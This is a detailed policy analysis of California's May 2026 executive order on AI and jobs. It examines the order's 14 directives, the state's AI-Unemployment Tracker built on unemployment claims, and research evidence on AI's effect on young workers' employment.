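# California's Executive Order N-6-26 on AI and jobs

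## Reading the order: who must do what, and by when

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-6-26* on May 21, 2026. It gives state agencies 14 numbered directives on artificial intelligence (AI) and employment. These cover measuring the jobs that AI displaces, warning workers earlier about layoffs, supporting and retraining people who lose work, and giving workers a share of what companies gain from AI. Most of what the agencies must produce is documents for the governor to read. The order places no duty on private employers.

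Newsom had issued two earlier AI orders, both on the state government's own use of AI. N-12-23, of September 6, 2023, set agencies to work on how the state could safely use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and on the risks to residents and state employees. Guidelines for buying AI products, staff training and pilot projects followed. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-5-26*, of March 30, 2026, went further on purchasing. It gave departments 120 days to recommend certifications in which vendors would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. It also ordered a pilot website or app to guide residents to public services by life event, such as finding a job. Tobey, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *California Governor issued Executive Order on AI workforce disruption*, describe the May order as a shift from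 procurement to the workforce. That is right, although directive 13 of the May order, on a single website for social services, largely overlaps with the March pilot.

### Why May 2026

The day before the signing, Meta laid off 8,000 people, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited AI in a memo to staff. Cisco and Block had recently given AI as a reason for cutting thousands of jobs, according to CalMatters' *After AI layoffs, Newsom orders state government to find ways to ease the pain* (2026). In February, the president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, and state labor leaders pledged to withhold support from a Newsom presidential campaign in 2028 unless he protected workers from AI. They objected in particular to his 2025 veto of a bill to stop employers from firing or disciplining people based solely on an automated system's decision. The state Senate passed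 a new version, the No Robo Bosses Act, two days before he signed the order.

On the day of that vote, Newsom spoke in Washington at a conference of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank (Miami Herald, 2026). He hinted at the coming order and talked of a need to "democratize the economy", Lia Russell of the Sacramento Bee reported in the Miami Herald article *Gavin Newsom orders California to plan for aid to workers* (2026).

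The order's recitals give a calmer official reason, that the state should act early to manage "potential disruptions" while study continues. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, welcomed the order but told CalMatters that "it's not enough to just study the issue". Her complaint describes the order's contents accurately. Newsom partly addressed it on September 30 by signing several workplace bills, including SB 951, which adds information about AI to layoff notices. Gonzalez praised the signings in the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

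### What legal force it has

The California Attorney General's *Opinion No. 92-804* (1992), drawing on a 1980 opinion, defines an executive order as "a formal written directive of the Governor" that guides subordinate officers in enforcing the law. The authority comes from Article V of the state constitution (reprinted by Ballotpedia as *Article V, California Constitution*). Section 1 gives the governor the supreme executive power, and section 4 lets him require agencies to provide information relating to their duties. Much of N-6-26 appears to use section 4, although Newsom invoked the constitution and statutes only in general terms.

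In the same opinion, the Attorney General also said that a governor cannot use an order to amend a statute or qualify how it operates. This limits what several of the tasks can achieve. Agencies can propose changes to Cal-WARN, California's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, which requires 60 days' notice of large layoffs, relocations and closures, but only the Legislature can enact them. A new legal right to severance pay would also need a statute.

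Newsom's pandemic orders changed the law because they were emergency orders, which the Emergency Services Act gives "the force and effect of law" (Public.Law, *Government Code section 8567*). In *Newsom v. Superior Court of Sutter County* (2021), the California Court of Appeal upheld the governor's power to issue "quasi-legislative" orders during an emergency. N-6-26, by contrast, declares no emergency and does not invoke the Emergency Services Act.

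Among law firms' notices to clients, Akin Gump's *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts* (2026) says most plainly that the order "does not have the force of law". That is true for companies and the public but a little too strong for agency heads, since the governor supervises the official conduct of executive officers and expects them to carry out his instructions.

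Nobody outside government can enforce the order either. Its last paragraph disclaims any rights or benefits "enforceable at law or in equity", so a laid-off worker could not sue an agency for delivering a report late or not at all. The March order and the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), a September order on AI safety, contain the same paragraph. Employers still have reason to read the order. In *California State Agencies Ordered to Study the Impact of AI in Employment* (2026), Duane Morris found no new obligations for them but expected the studies to inform later legislation and rules.

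Xavier Becerra won the election for governor on November 3, 2026 (Kuang, 2026, *It's official*), and under Article V he takes office on January 4, 2027, the Monday after January 1. One task in the order runs to the end of 2027, and several have no end date. Because these tasks are a governor's instructions to his own subordinates, Becerra can keep them, rewrite them or let them lapse.

### The agencies and the 14 directives

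Six bodies carry most of the work:

- The Labor and Workforce Development Agency (LWDA) oversees the state's labor departments and owes the governor most of the recommendations.
- The Employment Development Department (EDD), part of LWDA, runs unemployment insurance, receives layoff notices and publishes labor market statistics.
- The Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development (GO-Biz) works with companies, and houses the Office of the Small Business Advocate.
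- The Department of Finance prepares the governor's budget and the economic forecasts behind it.
- The Government Operations Agency manages the state's internal machinery, including purchasing, technology and personnel.
- The Jobs First Council coordinates state agencies' work on economic plans for California's 13 regions.

The table gives each directive in shortened form, with the 90-day and 180-day limits turned into dates.

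| No. | Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LWDA, GO-Biz, Department of Finance | Give the governor a review of research on how AI affects California's labor market and particular demographic groups, with best practices on early warning signals | August 19, 2026 |
| 2 | LWDA | Review Cal-WARN and recommend revisions that would make it a source of early warning data | November 17, 2026 |
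| 3a | LWDA | Submit a review of safety nets for displaced workers, including severance, stock and temporary subsidized jobs, with any recommendations | November 17, 2026 |
| 3b | LWDA | Submit a workplan for raising awareness of and enrollment in programs such as Work Share, which pays partial unemployment benefits when employers cut hours in place of layoffs | November 17, 2026 |
| 3c | LWDA, with the governor's service office | Identify, promote and enhance service opportunities for the long-term unemployed and others facing disruption | November 17, 2026 |
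| 3d | LWDA, with the Jobs First Council | Recommend better ways to connect unemployed people to training, including through Workforce Pell Grants, a federal program for short courses | November 17, 2026 |
| 4 | LWDA | Review how collective bargaining is dealing with AI and other new technology | October 15, 2026 |
| 5, first part | LWDA | Review whether training programs are fit for purpose and aimed at growing industries | October 15, 2026 |
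| 5, second part | EDD, with local workforce boards | Develop an "AI playbook" for helping dislocated workers, and advise the boards on using federal funds for AI literacy | None stated |
| 6 | EDD | Include a summary of business feedback on technology's role in hiring and workforce decisions in the California Labor Market Review | Twice a year through the end of 2027 |
| 7 | EDD | Launch a dashboard of AI's impacts on employment by sector, using unemployment insurance data | August 19, 2026 |
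| 8 | Jobs First Council | Work with local leaders to support regions with persistently high unemployment | None |
| 9 | Government Operations Agency | Give the governor options for steering AI development toward the public good, possibly with a portion of AI companies' revenue | October 15, 2026 |
| 10 | GO-Biz and its small-business office | Evaluate and, where appropriate, support worker ownership of companies | None |
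| 11 | GO-Biz | Help businesses, especially small ones, adopt "opportunity AI" | None |
| 12 | Colleges and universities | Evaluate and, where appropriate, expand preparation for future technology; evaluate adding on-the-job training | None |
| 13 | Health and Human Services Agency, with LWDA and others | Use a single state website to help residents find services they may qualify for | None |
| 14 | All the departments and agencies | Work the findings of Engaged California, the state's online public consultation, into the tasks above | None |

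In the table, "dislocated worker" is a federal term for someone laid off and unlikely to return to the same occupation, and "local workforce boards" are the regional bodies that spend federal training money and help people after layoffs. Engaged California had opened its round on AI earlier in May, according to StateScoop's *California Gov. Newsom signs executive order to prepare workforce for AI disruption* (2026).

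The 90-day and 180-day deadlines run from the day of signing, so they fell on August 19 and November 17, the same dates Duane Morris gives. The order states the October 15 deadline as a calendar date. All three dates have now passed. The deadline for the playbook is less clear. Akin Gump listed it as due on October 15, along with the review of training programs. The two tasks share a numbered paragraph, but the date is in the sentence about LWDA's review, and the sentence assigning the playbook to EDD has no date.

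### What the verbs demand

The 14 items in the table differ in weight, mostly because of their verbs.

"Launch", in directive 7, is the easiest to check, because it only requires that a dashboard exist by the due date. EDD's dashboard came out 55 days early. The state launched it on June 25 with the University of California's California Policy Lab, as Meberg (2026) reported in *California becomes the first state to launch a tool monitoring AI*. It is much harder to tell whether the dashboard displays "AI's impacts on employment", as the directive requires.

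Directive 4 requires only a "review", so LWDA could satisfy it by describing how unions and employers bargain over AI, without proposing anything. Directive 2 is stricter, since LWDA has to take a position on how Cal-WARN should change. Directive 3a calls for a review and "any recommendations", so a report with no recommendations would still satisfy it.

GO-Biz has the most discretion. It must "evaluate and, where appropriate, support" worker ownership, so it could comply by evaluating the idea and deciding that no support is appropriate. It must also promote "opportunity AI", a term Newsom left undefined, as Akin Gump pointed out. Without a definition or a deadline, it is hard to tell what would count as failing at this task.

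Colleges and universities "are requested to" act, rather than directed to, because private universities are not the governor's subordinates and the University of California has its own governing board, the Regents. Elsewhere, the qualifier "to the extent practicable" appears four times, including in directive 14, which is meant to bring the public's views into everything else. The order provides no money for any of the tasks.

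The order also doesn't require the agencies to publish their reviews. Directives 1, 2, 3 and 9 call for material to go to the governor, while directives 4 and 5 name no recipient. Only the dashboard and the business-feedback summary are public by nature. By contrast, Newsom's September order on AI safety requires the Government Operations Agency to publicly post its criteria for the organizations that will check AI models. Outsiders can judge most of the work under the jobs order only if the governor's office or the agency chooses to release it.

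### Two common misreadings

The first concerns directive 6. Duane Morris wrote of "reporting requirements around technology's role in hiring" and advised employers to expect closer monitoring by the state. But the directive requires EDD, not businesses, to report. EDD must summarize the feedback businesses give it, and they don't have to give any. Rosenquist, MacDonald and colleagues, in *California Executive Order Focuses on Worker Protections for Disruption Caused by AI*, correctly describe the task as an EDD report of business feedback, as does CDF Labor Law (2026).

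The directive concerns technology's part in "determining hiring or workforce decisions", which in context means whether adopting technology leads a company to hire fewer or different people. The Miami Herald misreported this when it said EDD would report on how businesses use AI to make hiring decisions, which would cover, for instance, software that screens applicants. A company could have no AI in its personnel office and still have stopped recruiting programmers because of AI.

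The other misreading comes from the governor's own press release, *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), which lists "universal basic capital concepts" among the policies the state will explore. Universal basic capital means giving everyone a stake in income-producing assets rather than a regular cash payment. The phrase does not appear in the order. The nearest wording is a recital praising "universal access to capital" through CalKIDS, the state's savings accounts for children. Directive 9 raises the possibility of putting some of AI companies' revenue toward beneficial uses of AI, and Directive 10 concerns employees who own their companies, but neither would give every Californian an asset.

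By the evening of the signing, some news stories had overstated what the order requires. SiliconANGLE's *California to explore possible subsidies for companies that don't replace workers* (2026) reported that Newsom had ordered a study of universal basic income, which appears in neither the release nor the order. The Miami Herald story said agencies would draft regulations, but the order asks for reviews and recommendations. Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Targets AI Job Displacement in Seeking Agency Proposals* (2026) correctly reported the same day that agencies will conduct studies and make recommendations. Where the release and the order differ, agencies must follow the order.

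### Unemployment insurance, exposure and the ways a job disappears

Directive 7 ties the dashboard to unemployment insurance, a public program that pays people part of their former wages for a limited time after they lose a job through no fault of their own. Employers fund it through a payroll tax. A person's application to EDD for benefits after losing work is called an initial claim. People who quit without good cause generally do not qualify, and neither do most self-employed people or graduates who have yet to find a first job. Employers also report each employee's wages to EDD every quarter. Newsom did not specify which of these records the dashboard should use, and EDD built it on initial claims.

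A claim form does not show whether AI played a part in the job loss. Analysts therefore sort claims by AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or is already used for. A customer-service agent who mostly answers written questions would score high and a roofer low. The score describes the occupation, so a worker in a high-scoring one may lose the job or may keep it and get more done with AI. Directive 5 refers to "occupations exposed to AI" but doesn't specify how to measure exposure.

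Employers can also cut jobs without anyone filing a claim. Suppose a company has 200 customer-service agents and, after installing an AI system, wants only 160. It can lay off 40 people. Most of them can then claim benefits, and the company must give notice if the cut is large enough for Cal-WARN to apply. Or it can shrink through attrition, which means not replacing people who leave. If 40 agents quit or retire in an ordinary year, a hiring freeze would bring the company to 160 within twelve months without any dismissals.

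The same 40 jobs are gone either way, but a hiring freeze affects people the company would otherwise have hired. Many of them are young, and because they were never hired, they have no job loss to report. Directive 6 is the only one of the 14 directives that mentions hiring.

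## Tracking job loss through unemployment claims

EDD and the California Policy Lab launched a dashboard called the California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT) in June 2026. Each month it counts initial claims and sorts them by how exposed the claimant's last occupation is to AI. Users can also break the claims down by age, education, gender, industry, race and ethnicity, and region.

Through October 2026, the tracker has shown no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations. This is only limited evidence against AI job losses, since by a rough calculation from the Lab's figures, employers could lay off more than 20,000 exposed workers a year because of AI and barely change the state total.

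### From a claim form to a data point

People who apply for unemployment insurance choose their last occupation from a drop-down list, and nobody verifies the choice. The tracker uses that occupation to give each claim two exposure scores. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and the first findings.

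Potential exposure is an estimate of what AI could do. Eloundou and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and universities, published the measure in the journal Science in 2024. Human raters judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time needed for each of 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 if it could not. When the raters disagreed, ChatGPT's assessment broke the tie. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, with more weight on the tasks that workers rate as important.

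Observed exposure is based on what people use AI for. Handa and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbot, calculated what share of Claude conversations in December 2024 and January 2025 involved each task. If several occupations include the same task, each gets an equal part of that task's share. An occupation's score is the sum of its parts.

The two measures can rank jobs in opposite order. In their technical appendix, Hyman and colleagues give a simplified example with online merchants and casino cashiers. Both record and execute sales, and the cashiers also log phone calls. A language model could speed up both of the merchants' tasks, so their potential score is 1. The cashiers, who handle chips and cash, score 0.5. But if 60% of Claude use went to recording sales, 30% to executing them and 10% to logging calls, the merchants' observed score would be 0.45 and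 the cashiers' 0.55.

The two measures can differ just as much for real occupations. Computer programmers score 95% for potential exposure and account for 6.16% of observed use. Proofreaders score 97.5% and 0.04%, and telephone operators 89.5% and 0.00%. The observed score is a share of everything people do with Claude, so the score for proofreaders could be low because there are few of them or because they use a different product, even if AI does much of their work. Across all occupations, the correlation between the two measures is a moderate 0.55.

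Applying the scores to unemployment claims loses detail, because EDD's claim forms use broad codes from an older federal catalog of jobs, while both measures score the narrower occupations in the current federal classification. The Lab therefore gives each broad code the average score of the occupations it covers, weighted by how many Californians worked in each in May 2021. The code for "computing and account-recording occupations" gets a potential score of 0.533. It covers bookkeepers, who score 0.802 on their own, and stock clerks, who score 0.182, so a stock clerk who picks that code counts as highly exposed.

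The cut-offs for the exposure groups are:

| Group | Potential score | Observed score | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (top 25% of scores) | 0.49 or more | 0.107 or more | Software developers, customer service representatives |
| Moderate (middle 50%) | 0.12 to 0.48 | 0.011 to 0.106 | |
| Low (bottom 25%) | Below 0.12 | Below 0.011 | Heavy truck drivers, nursing assistants |

The observed cut-offs look tiny because they are apparently percentages of all Claude use. When Hyman and colleagues tried narrower definitions of high exposure, down to the top 1% of scores, the spikes in claims became sharper but the overall trends stayed the same.

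Finally, the tracker adds up the claims in each group by calendar month. It counts claims rather than people, so someone who returns to work, loses the job again and reopens an earlier claim is counted again. Most of the charts show a three-month moving average, which smooths out short-term jumps. To compare groups of different sizes, the Lab scales each group's claims so that November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, equals 100. It also compares recent claims with those from 2017 through early 2020. The charts leave out March 2020 through January 2022 because the pandemic surge in claims would make other changes hard to see.

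### What the first report found

Statewide, claims from the three groups moved roughly in parallel from 2019 through May 2026. On the potential measure, highly exposed occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023–2025, up from 27.8% in 2017–2019. Hyman and colleagues describe the share as broadly stable and found no statistically significant increase. Even so, 2.5 percentage points amounts to about 4,000 claims a month at the recent volume of roughly 165,000.

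The pattern was different for claimants with bachelor's degrees. Those whose jobs were highly exposed to AI were filing about 13,000 claims a month in November 2022 and more than 22,000 in July 2023, a rise of 69%. In May 2026 they were still filing about 16,000, 23% more than in November 2022. Claims from graduates in low-exposure jobs rose less.

The California Policy Lab's press release, *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026), gives the same figures for people with master's degrees and doctorates, which is almost certainly an error. People with only a bachelor's degree filed 32.3% of the highly exposed claims in 2023–2025, and those with higher degrees filed 13.7%. With about 50,000 highly exposed claims a month, those shares come to roughly 16,000 and 7,000 claims.

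Highly exposed claims also rose by more than 50% in the San Francisco Bay Area after ChatGPT's release and stayed high relative to the rest of the state. "Bay Area" here means San Francisco, San Mateo, Santa Clara and San Benito counties. Oakland and the rest of the East Bay are in a separate region.

The increase was largest in professional services, which includes many software developers, and in information. Claims in professional services remained elevated. Claims in information have fallen back to their level before ChatGPT, according to the California Policy Lab's press release, which dates the leveling-out to late 2025. The industry figures may lag behind the rest, since a note to the report's industry charts gives the second quarter of 2025 as the last data available.

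The report found no clear divergence by age and no large differences by gender or race. Studies of company headcounts, by contrast, found losses among entry-level workers in exposed occupations. The tracker is a poor test of those studies because young workers are less likely to claim benefits.

### Is AI behind the increases?

Hyman and colleagues think the initial rise in 2023 probably reflects the aftermath of the pandemic, when technology companies shed workers they had hired during the remote-work boom. High interest rates are another possible cause. They find the still-elevated claims in 2025 and 2026 harder to explain without AI.

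The timing fits the first part of that account. Claims from exposed graduates peaked only eight months after ChatGPT came out, when few companies could have reorganized around it. They then fell by more than a quarter while AI systems became far more capable and more widely used. If AI were the main cause, one would expect claims to have generally risen over that period.

The researchers compared pairs of groups by measuring how the gap between their indexed claims in each month differed from the gap in November 2022. They find the comparison between highly exposed workers in the Bay Area and those in the rest of California most persuasive, because the two groups had followed similar paths before ChatGPT's release. Afterward, claims were persistently higher in the Bay Area. Among graduates, by contrast, the gap between high- and low-exposure jobs was already changing before November 2022.

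Even the Bay Area comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of the technology downturn, which would also have hit the Bay Area harder than Fresno or San Diego. Each comparison also has just one number per group per month, so ordinary margins of error can't be calculated. Hyman and colleagues call the exercise "purely descriptive", but at one point in the main report they write of the Bay Area that "AI-related developments have played a role in elevated UI claims". Their data don't establish this, as they acknowledge in their section on limitations.

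The tracker also counts claims without dividing them by the number of people employed. If more Californians with degrees work in exposed occupations now than in 2019, they will file more claims even if each worker's risk of a layoff is unchanged. Their share of all claims has a similar weakness, because it rises when layoffs fall among truck drivers or farm workers.

The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics has released its own AI-exposure categories. In *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*, director Nancy Farias said the California Employment Development Department (EDD) was working to combine such measures with the state's employment data. If that work produces counts of people employed in each category, the state could publish unemployment claims per 1,000 workers.

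### The figures since May

New data come out monthly, usually about two weeks after the month ends. The latest figures, for October, were scheduled for release on November 12. The table gives three-month averages for highly exposed claims from the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026).

| Data through | Potential measure | Observed measure | Seasonally adjusted |
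|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 52,300 | 70,300 | No |
| July 2026 | 52,800 | 72,500 | No |
| August 2026 | 52,200 | 71,800 | No |
| September 2026 | 49,900 | 65,300 | No |
| September 2026 | 50,500 | 65,800 | Yes |
| October 2026 | 49,800 | 64,500 | Yes |

In October, unemployment claims from workers highly exposed to AI fell 1.3% based on potential exposure and 2.0% based on observed exposure. The Lab said these declines and the earlier changes were within the range of recent fluctuations, so the statewide finding from June still holds.

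September appears twice because the Lab switched to seasonally adjusted averages in its October update, so comparing October's 64,500 with August's 71,800 would exaggerate the decline. The September update confusingly mixed the two measures, reporting a modest increase in seasonally adjusted claims and then unadjusted averages that had fallen by 4.4% and 9.1%. Both can be true if claims usually drop at that time of year.

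The monthly notes cover only statewide totals. Anyone can use the downloadable data to check whether claims from graduates, the Bay Area or professional services are still elevated.

The published schedule ends with December's figures, due on January 14, 2027, ten days after Becerra takes office. The order doesn't require EDD to maintain the dashboard after that.

### A test on six layoffs

Hyman and colleagues also checked whether claims data would show layoffs already linked to AI. They chose six large employers that had publicly announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025, in cases where company statements and news coverage made the link plausible. They took the planned layoff dates from the employers' legally required notices, then counted claims from those employers' workers in the ten weeks before and after.

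Before the layoffs, workers at the six employers together filed about 100 claims a week, consistent with ordinary turnover. Claims jumped in the week of the layoffs and stayed high in the following weeks. After adjusting for normal turnover, the researchers estimate that roughly 58% of the affected workers filed within ten weeks. Workers in highly exposed occupations filed a disproportionate number of the claims. Confidentiality rules prevented the Lab from publishing figures for each employer.

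Most of the workers in these layoffs (58%) filed for unemployment insurance, even though the benefit is at most $450 a week, or 15% of the pay of a programmer who earned $3,000 a week. This answers a reasonable objection to the method, that well-paid office workers don't bother to file.

The test does not show that the tracker can distinguish AI layoffs from other layoffs. The researchers knew the employers and dates in advance, and any mass layoff at a software company would produce a jump in claims from exposed occupations. The attribution of these six layoffs to AI relies on the employers' own explanations.

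### How big a layoff would have to be

We can use the filing rate to estimate how a layoff would affect the statewide figures. Suppose a company lays off 1,000 Californians at the start of a month, all of them in highly exposed occupations. At the 58% rate, 580 file within ten weeks, so all their claims fall within one three-month window. The three-month average rises by 580 ÷ 3, or about 193 claims, which is 0.4% of the 49,800 base and far too small an increase to notice.

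The average fell by about 700 in October on the potential measure, which the Lab considered unremarkable. Employers would have to lay off about 3,600 highly exposed workers at once to raise the average by the same amount (700 × 3 ÷ 0.58). On the observed measure, where the average fell by 1,300 in October, they would have to lay off about 6,700. Layoffs would have to be larger than this to stand out from ordinary monthly changes.

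Meta laid off 8,000 people in May, many of whom worked outside California. Even if all of them had lived in the state and worked in highly exposed occupations, the average would have risen by about 1,550 claims, or 3.1%, and the increase would have disappeared a few months later.

Gradual losses are even harder to see. If AI led employers to lay off an extra 2,000 highly exposed workers every month, or 24,000 a year, monthly claims would rise by about 1,160, or 2.3%. That is similar to the changes the Lab already treats as normal. Employers would have to lay off about 8,600 extra workers a month, or more than 100,000 a year, to cause a sustained rise of 10%, which would be hard to miss.

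These estimates depend on the 58% filing rate, which comes from large, well-publicized layoffs. If only 30% of workers filed after smaller layoffs, nearly twice as many would have to be laid off to produce the same number of claims.

Layoffs show up more clearly in the data for smaller groups. The same 1,000 layoffs would raise the average for highly exposed bachelor's holders by 1.2% if all the laid-off workers had that degree, because the base is only about 16,000. The effect on a single industry or region could be larger. The breakdowns are therefore more useful than the state total for early warning, although they vary more from month to month.

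### Who never appears in the data

The biggest gap in the tracker is people whom employers never hired. If the customer-service company laid off its 40 agents, about 23 would file claims, based on the 58% rate. If it froze hiring instead, nobody would file a claim as a result. If companies mainly use AI to avoid hiring, the tracker could stay flat for years while the number of jobs falls.

Job loss among the youngest workers is especially hard to track. Many haven't worked long enough to qualify for benefits, and the tracker's charts leave out claimants aged 16 to 25 because their small numbers make the data noisy. Figures for this age group are available only in the data file.

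California Policy Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions about the California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) acknowledges that many people who lose jobs never file a claim. Some workers are ineligible because of immigration status. Others don't know about the program, find a new job quickly or leave the labor force. The self-employed people missing from the claims include gig workers and freelance translators or illustrators whose clients may have turned to AI.

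Severance pay may also keep people out of the data, at least for a while. Someone who receives six months' severance has less reason to apply immediately, and the tracker dates a claim by when the person files, not when the job ended. Claims from a layoff with generous severance could therefore appear late and be spread over many months.

For those who do file, the tracker records only the initial claim, at the start of unemployment. It counts a programmer who finds an equally good job in three weeks the same as one who searches for a year and then takes a large pay cut, although the second case should worry the state more.

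The exposure scores are also becoming dated, since the observed measure still relies on Claude conversations from the winter of 2024–2025. Hyman and colleagues reran the statewide analysis with an updated measure that Anthropic released in March 2026, which also covers business use, and again found no break in the trend.

Directive 7 asked for a dashboard of "AI's impacts on employment across various sectors". The tracker breaks its data down by sector, but it shows unemployment claims and exposure to AI rather than AI's effects on employment. No state could have literally met the directive's wording within 90 days because, as the California Policy Lab points out, no existing dataset can definitively identify whether AI caused a particular job loss.

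### What news reports got wrong

The tracker doesn't show whether AI played a role in a job loss, though several news stories said it would. GovTech's *California Launches Tracker for AI-Related Job Losses* reported that the dashboard would provide data on people claiming unemployment insurance "and whether AI played a role". A software developer's claim counts as highly exposed even if the job was lost because the employer lost a big client, and a truck driver's claim counts as low exposure even if the employer switched to automated vehicles.

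TechRadar's *New report claims AI is leading to job layoffs* misstates the report, which does not claim that AI is leading to layoffs. The article also said that California "leads the way for AI-induced layoffs", but Hyman and colleagues did not compare California's claims with any other state's. California was, however, the first state to track claims by AI exposure.

The state and the Lab contributed to some of this confusion. The report's title refers to tracking "AI-related job loss", and the California Employment Development Department's web page hosting the dashboard, *AI and the Labor Market*, describes "early signs of possible AI-induced job loss". Further down, the same page explains that the tracker provides a descriptive signal, not causal evidence. "Claims from AI-exposed occupations" would have been a more accurate name.

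How much the cause of a job loss matters depends on how officials use the data. The California Employment Development Department's *Introducing The Nation's First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) says the tracker will help the state see where people may need job-search help, retraining or advice on health coverage. The cause is often secondary for that purpose, because a laid-off programmer in San Jose needs help whether AI or high interest rates ended the job. But the state would need to know the cause to judge a policy aimed specifically at AI, such as a charge on companies that automate. Route Fifty's *California has started to track AI-related job loss* (2026) reported that experts were urging decision-makers to be cautious with the data.

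### Asking businesses directly

The twice-yearly summary of business feedback under directive 6 could cover some of what unemployment claims miss. For example, a business can report that it stopped recruiting junior staff because of AI, which claims don't record. The summary is to appear in the California Labor Market Review, which Reed Smith's *What's new in California's response to AI workforce disruption* describes as a monthly EDD publication.

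It is not clear whether EDD has published a first summary. The order sets no date for one, but a twice-yearly schedule starting from the signing would put it in late November 2026. EDD's July post on the tracker and its later statement on the federal exposure categories describe the department's work on AI and jobs, but neither mentions the business feedback.

The directive also leaves the method to EDD. "Feedback" could mean a proper survey or a few conversations with employers already in touch with the department. Some companies may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because it sounds better to investors than weak sales, while others may keep quiet about automation to avoid a dispute with a union.

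To be of much use, the summaries would need to be based on the same questions, asked of a broad sample of employers each time, and report how many answered, by industry and size. The most valuable question would be how many positions a company left unfilled in the past six months because of AI, and in which occupations. EDD could then compare the answers with the tracker's figures for the same industries. If employers in professional services reported many unfilled positions while claims there stayed level, that would suggest the losses were coming from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

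## Weighing the wider evidence on AI and jobs

Directive 1 asked state agencies to review the research on AI's labor-market effects and identify good early warning signals. The research available in December 2026 suggests young people are having more trouble getting into occupations exposed to AI. AI is probably part of the reason, though economists disagree about how large a part. The main studies have not found widespread layoffs caused by AI. Nearly all the evidence is national, so applying it to California takes some judgment.

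### Payroll records

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payroll for firms employing more than 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen followed a fixed set of those firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 through June 2026. They ranked occupations by potential exposure, one of the two scores in California's tracker, and divided them into five groups.

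Employment in the group most exposed to AI grew about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose about 10% in the other three. That puts employment in the two exposed groups 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

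Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring. Separations, which include quits and layoffs, fell among young workers in general, and at least as much in exposed jobs as in unexposed ones. If employers were laying off young workers and using AI instead, separations from exposed jobs should have risen.

The 19% figure probably overstates the gap in the whole economy. The sample leans toward large employers, and about 30% of the job titles were missing, although the researchers filled in many from the same worker's other records. They also compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

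For professional, information and financial services, however, the two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points. They differ mostly in education, health care and public administration, and some of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The finding is therefore most secure for the kinds of office work common in the Bay Area. The closest figure to one for California is for the West, where employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed group fell about 21%, compared with about 7% in the South.

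ADP gives money to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, and outside researchers can't rerun the analysis on ADP's confidential records. But anyone can download the occupation-level results and follow them in the lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which the lab updates monthly.

### Household surveys

The Budget Lab at Yale has run the best-known test of whether AI is changing the labor market as a whole. Its researchers explained in a 2025 article for Brookings that they measured how the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release, reasoning that large-scale automation would leave fewer people in the jobs most at risk. They found broad stability. The lab's update of October 14, 2026, again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

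This is good evidence against mass displacement, but it doesn't contradict the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. A 21-point shortfall among those workers comes to at most 1.2% of all jobs (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21) over three and a half years, which a test that pools all ages could easily miss.

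A survey study of recent graduates is harder to reconcile with the payroll data. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers or with older graduates and young people without degrees. A broader rate that also counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking was nearly two percentage points higher, but it showed no significant rise either.

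One explanation is that graduates who can't get the job they trained for take a worse one. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment among graduates with the most AI-exposed majors was initially 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower. Earnings fell partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu's measure counts a computer science graduate who works in a shop as employed. Their average also includes nurses and teachers, and the survey has few respondents in any one group of young workers, so they could have missed a moderate effect on the most exposed majors.

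Several economists at the regional Federal Reserve banks have used data on people moving in and out of work. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people were taking longer to find jobs rather than losing them faster. Researchers at the Dallas Fed had reported in January that lower youth employment in exposed occupations came mainly from fewer people moving straight into work from outside the labor force, as many graduates do. They did not find that unemployed young people were having unusual trouble getting hired. The two accounts differ on that point, but neither attributes the decline in employment to layoffs.

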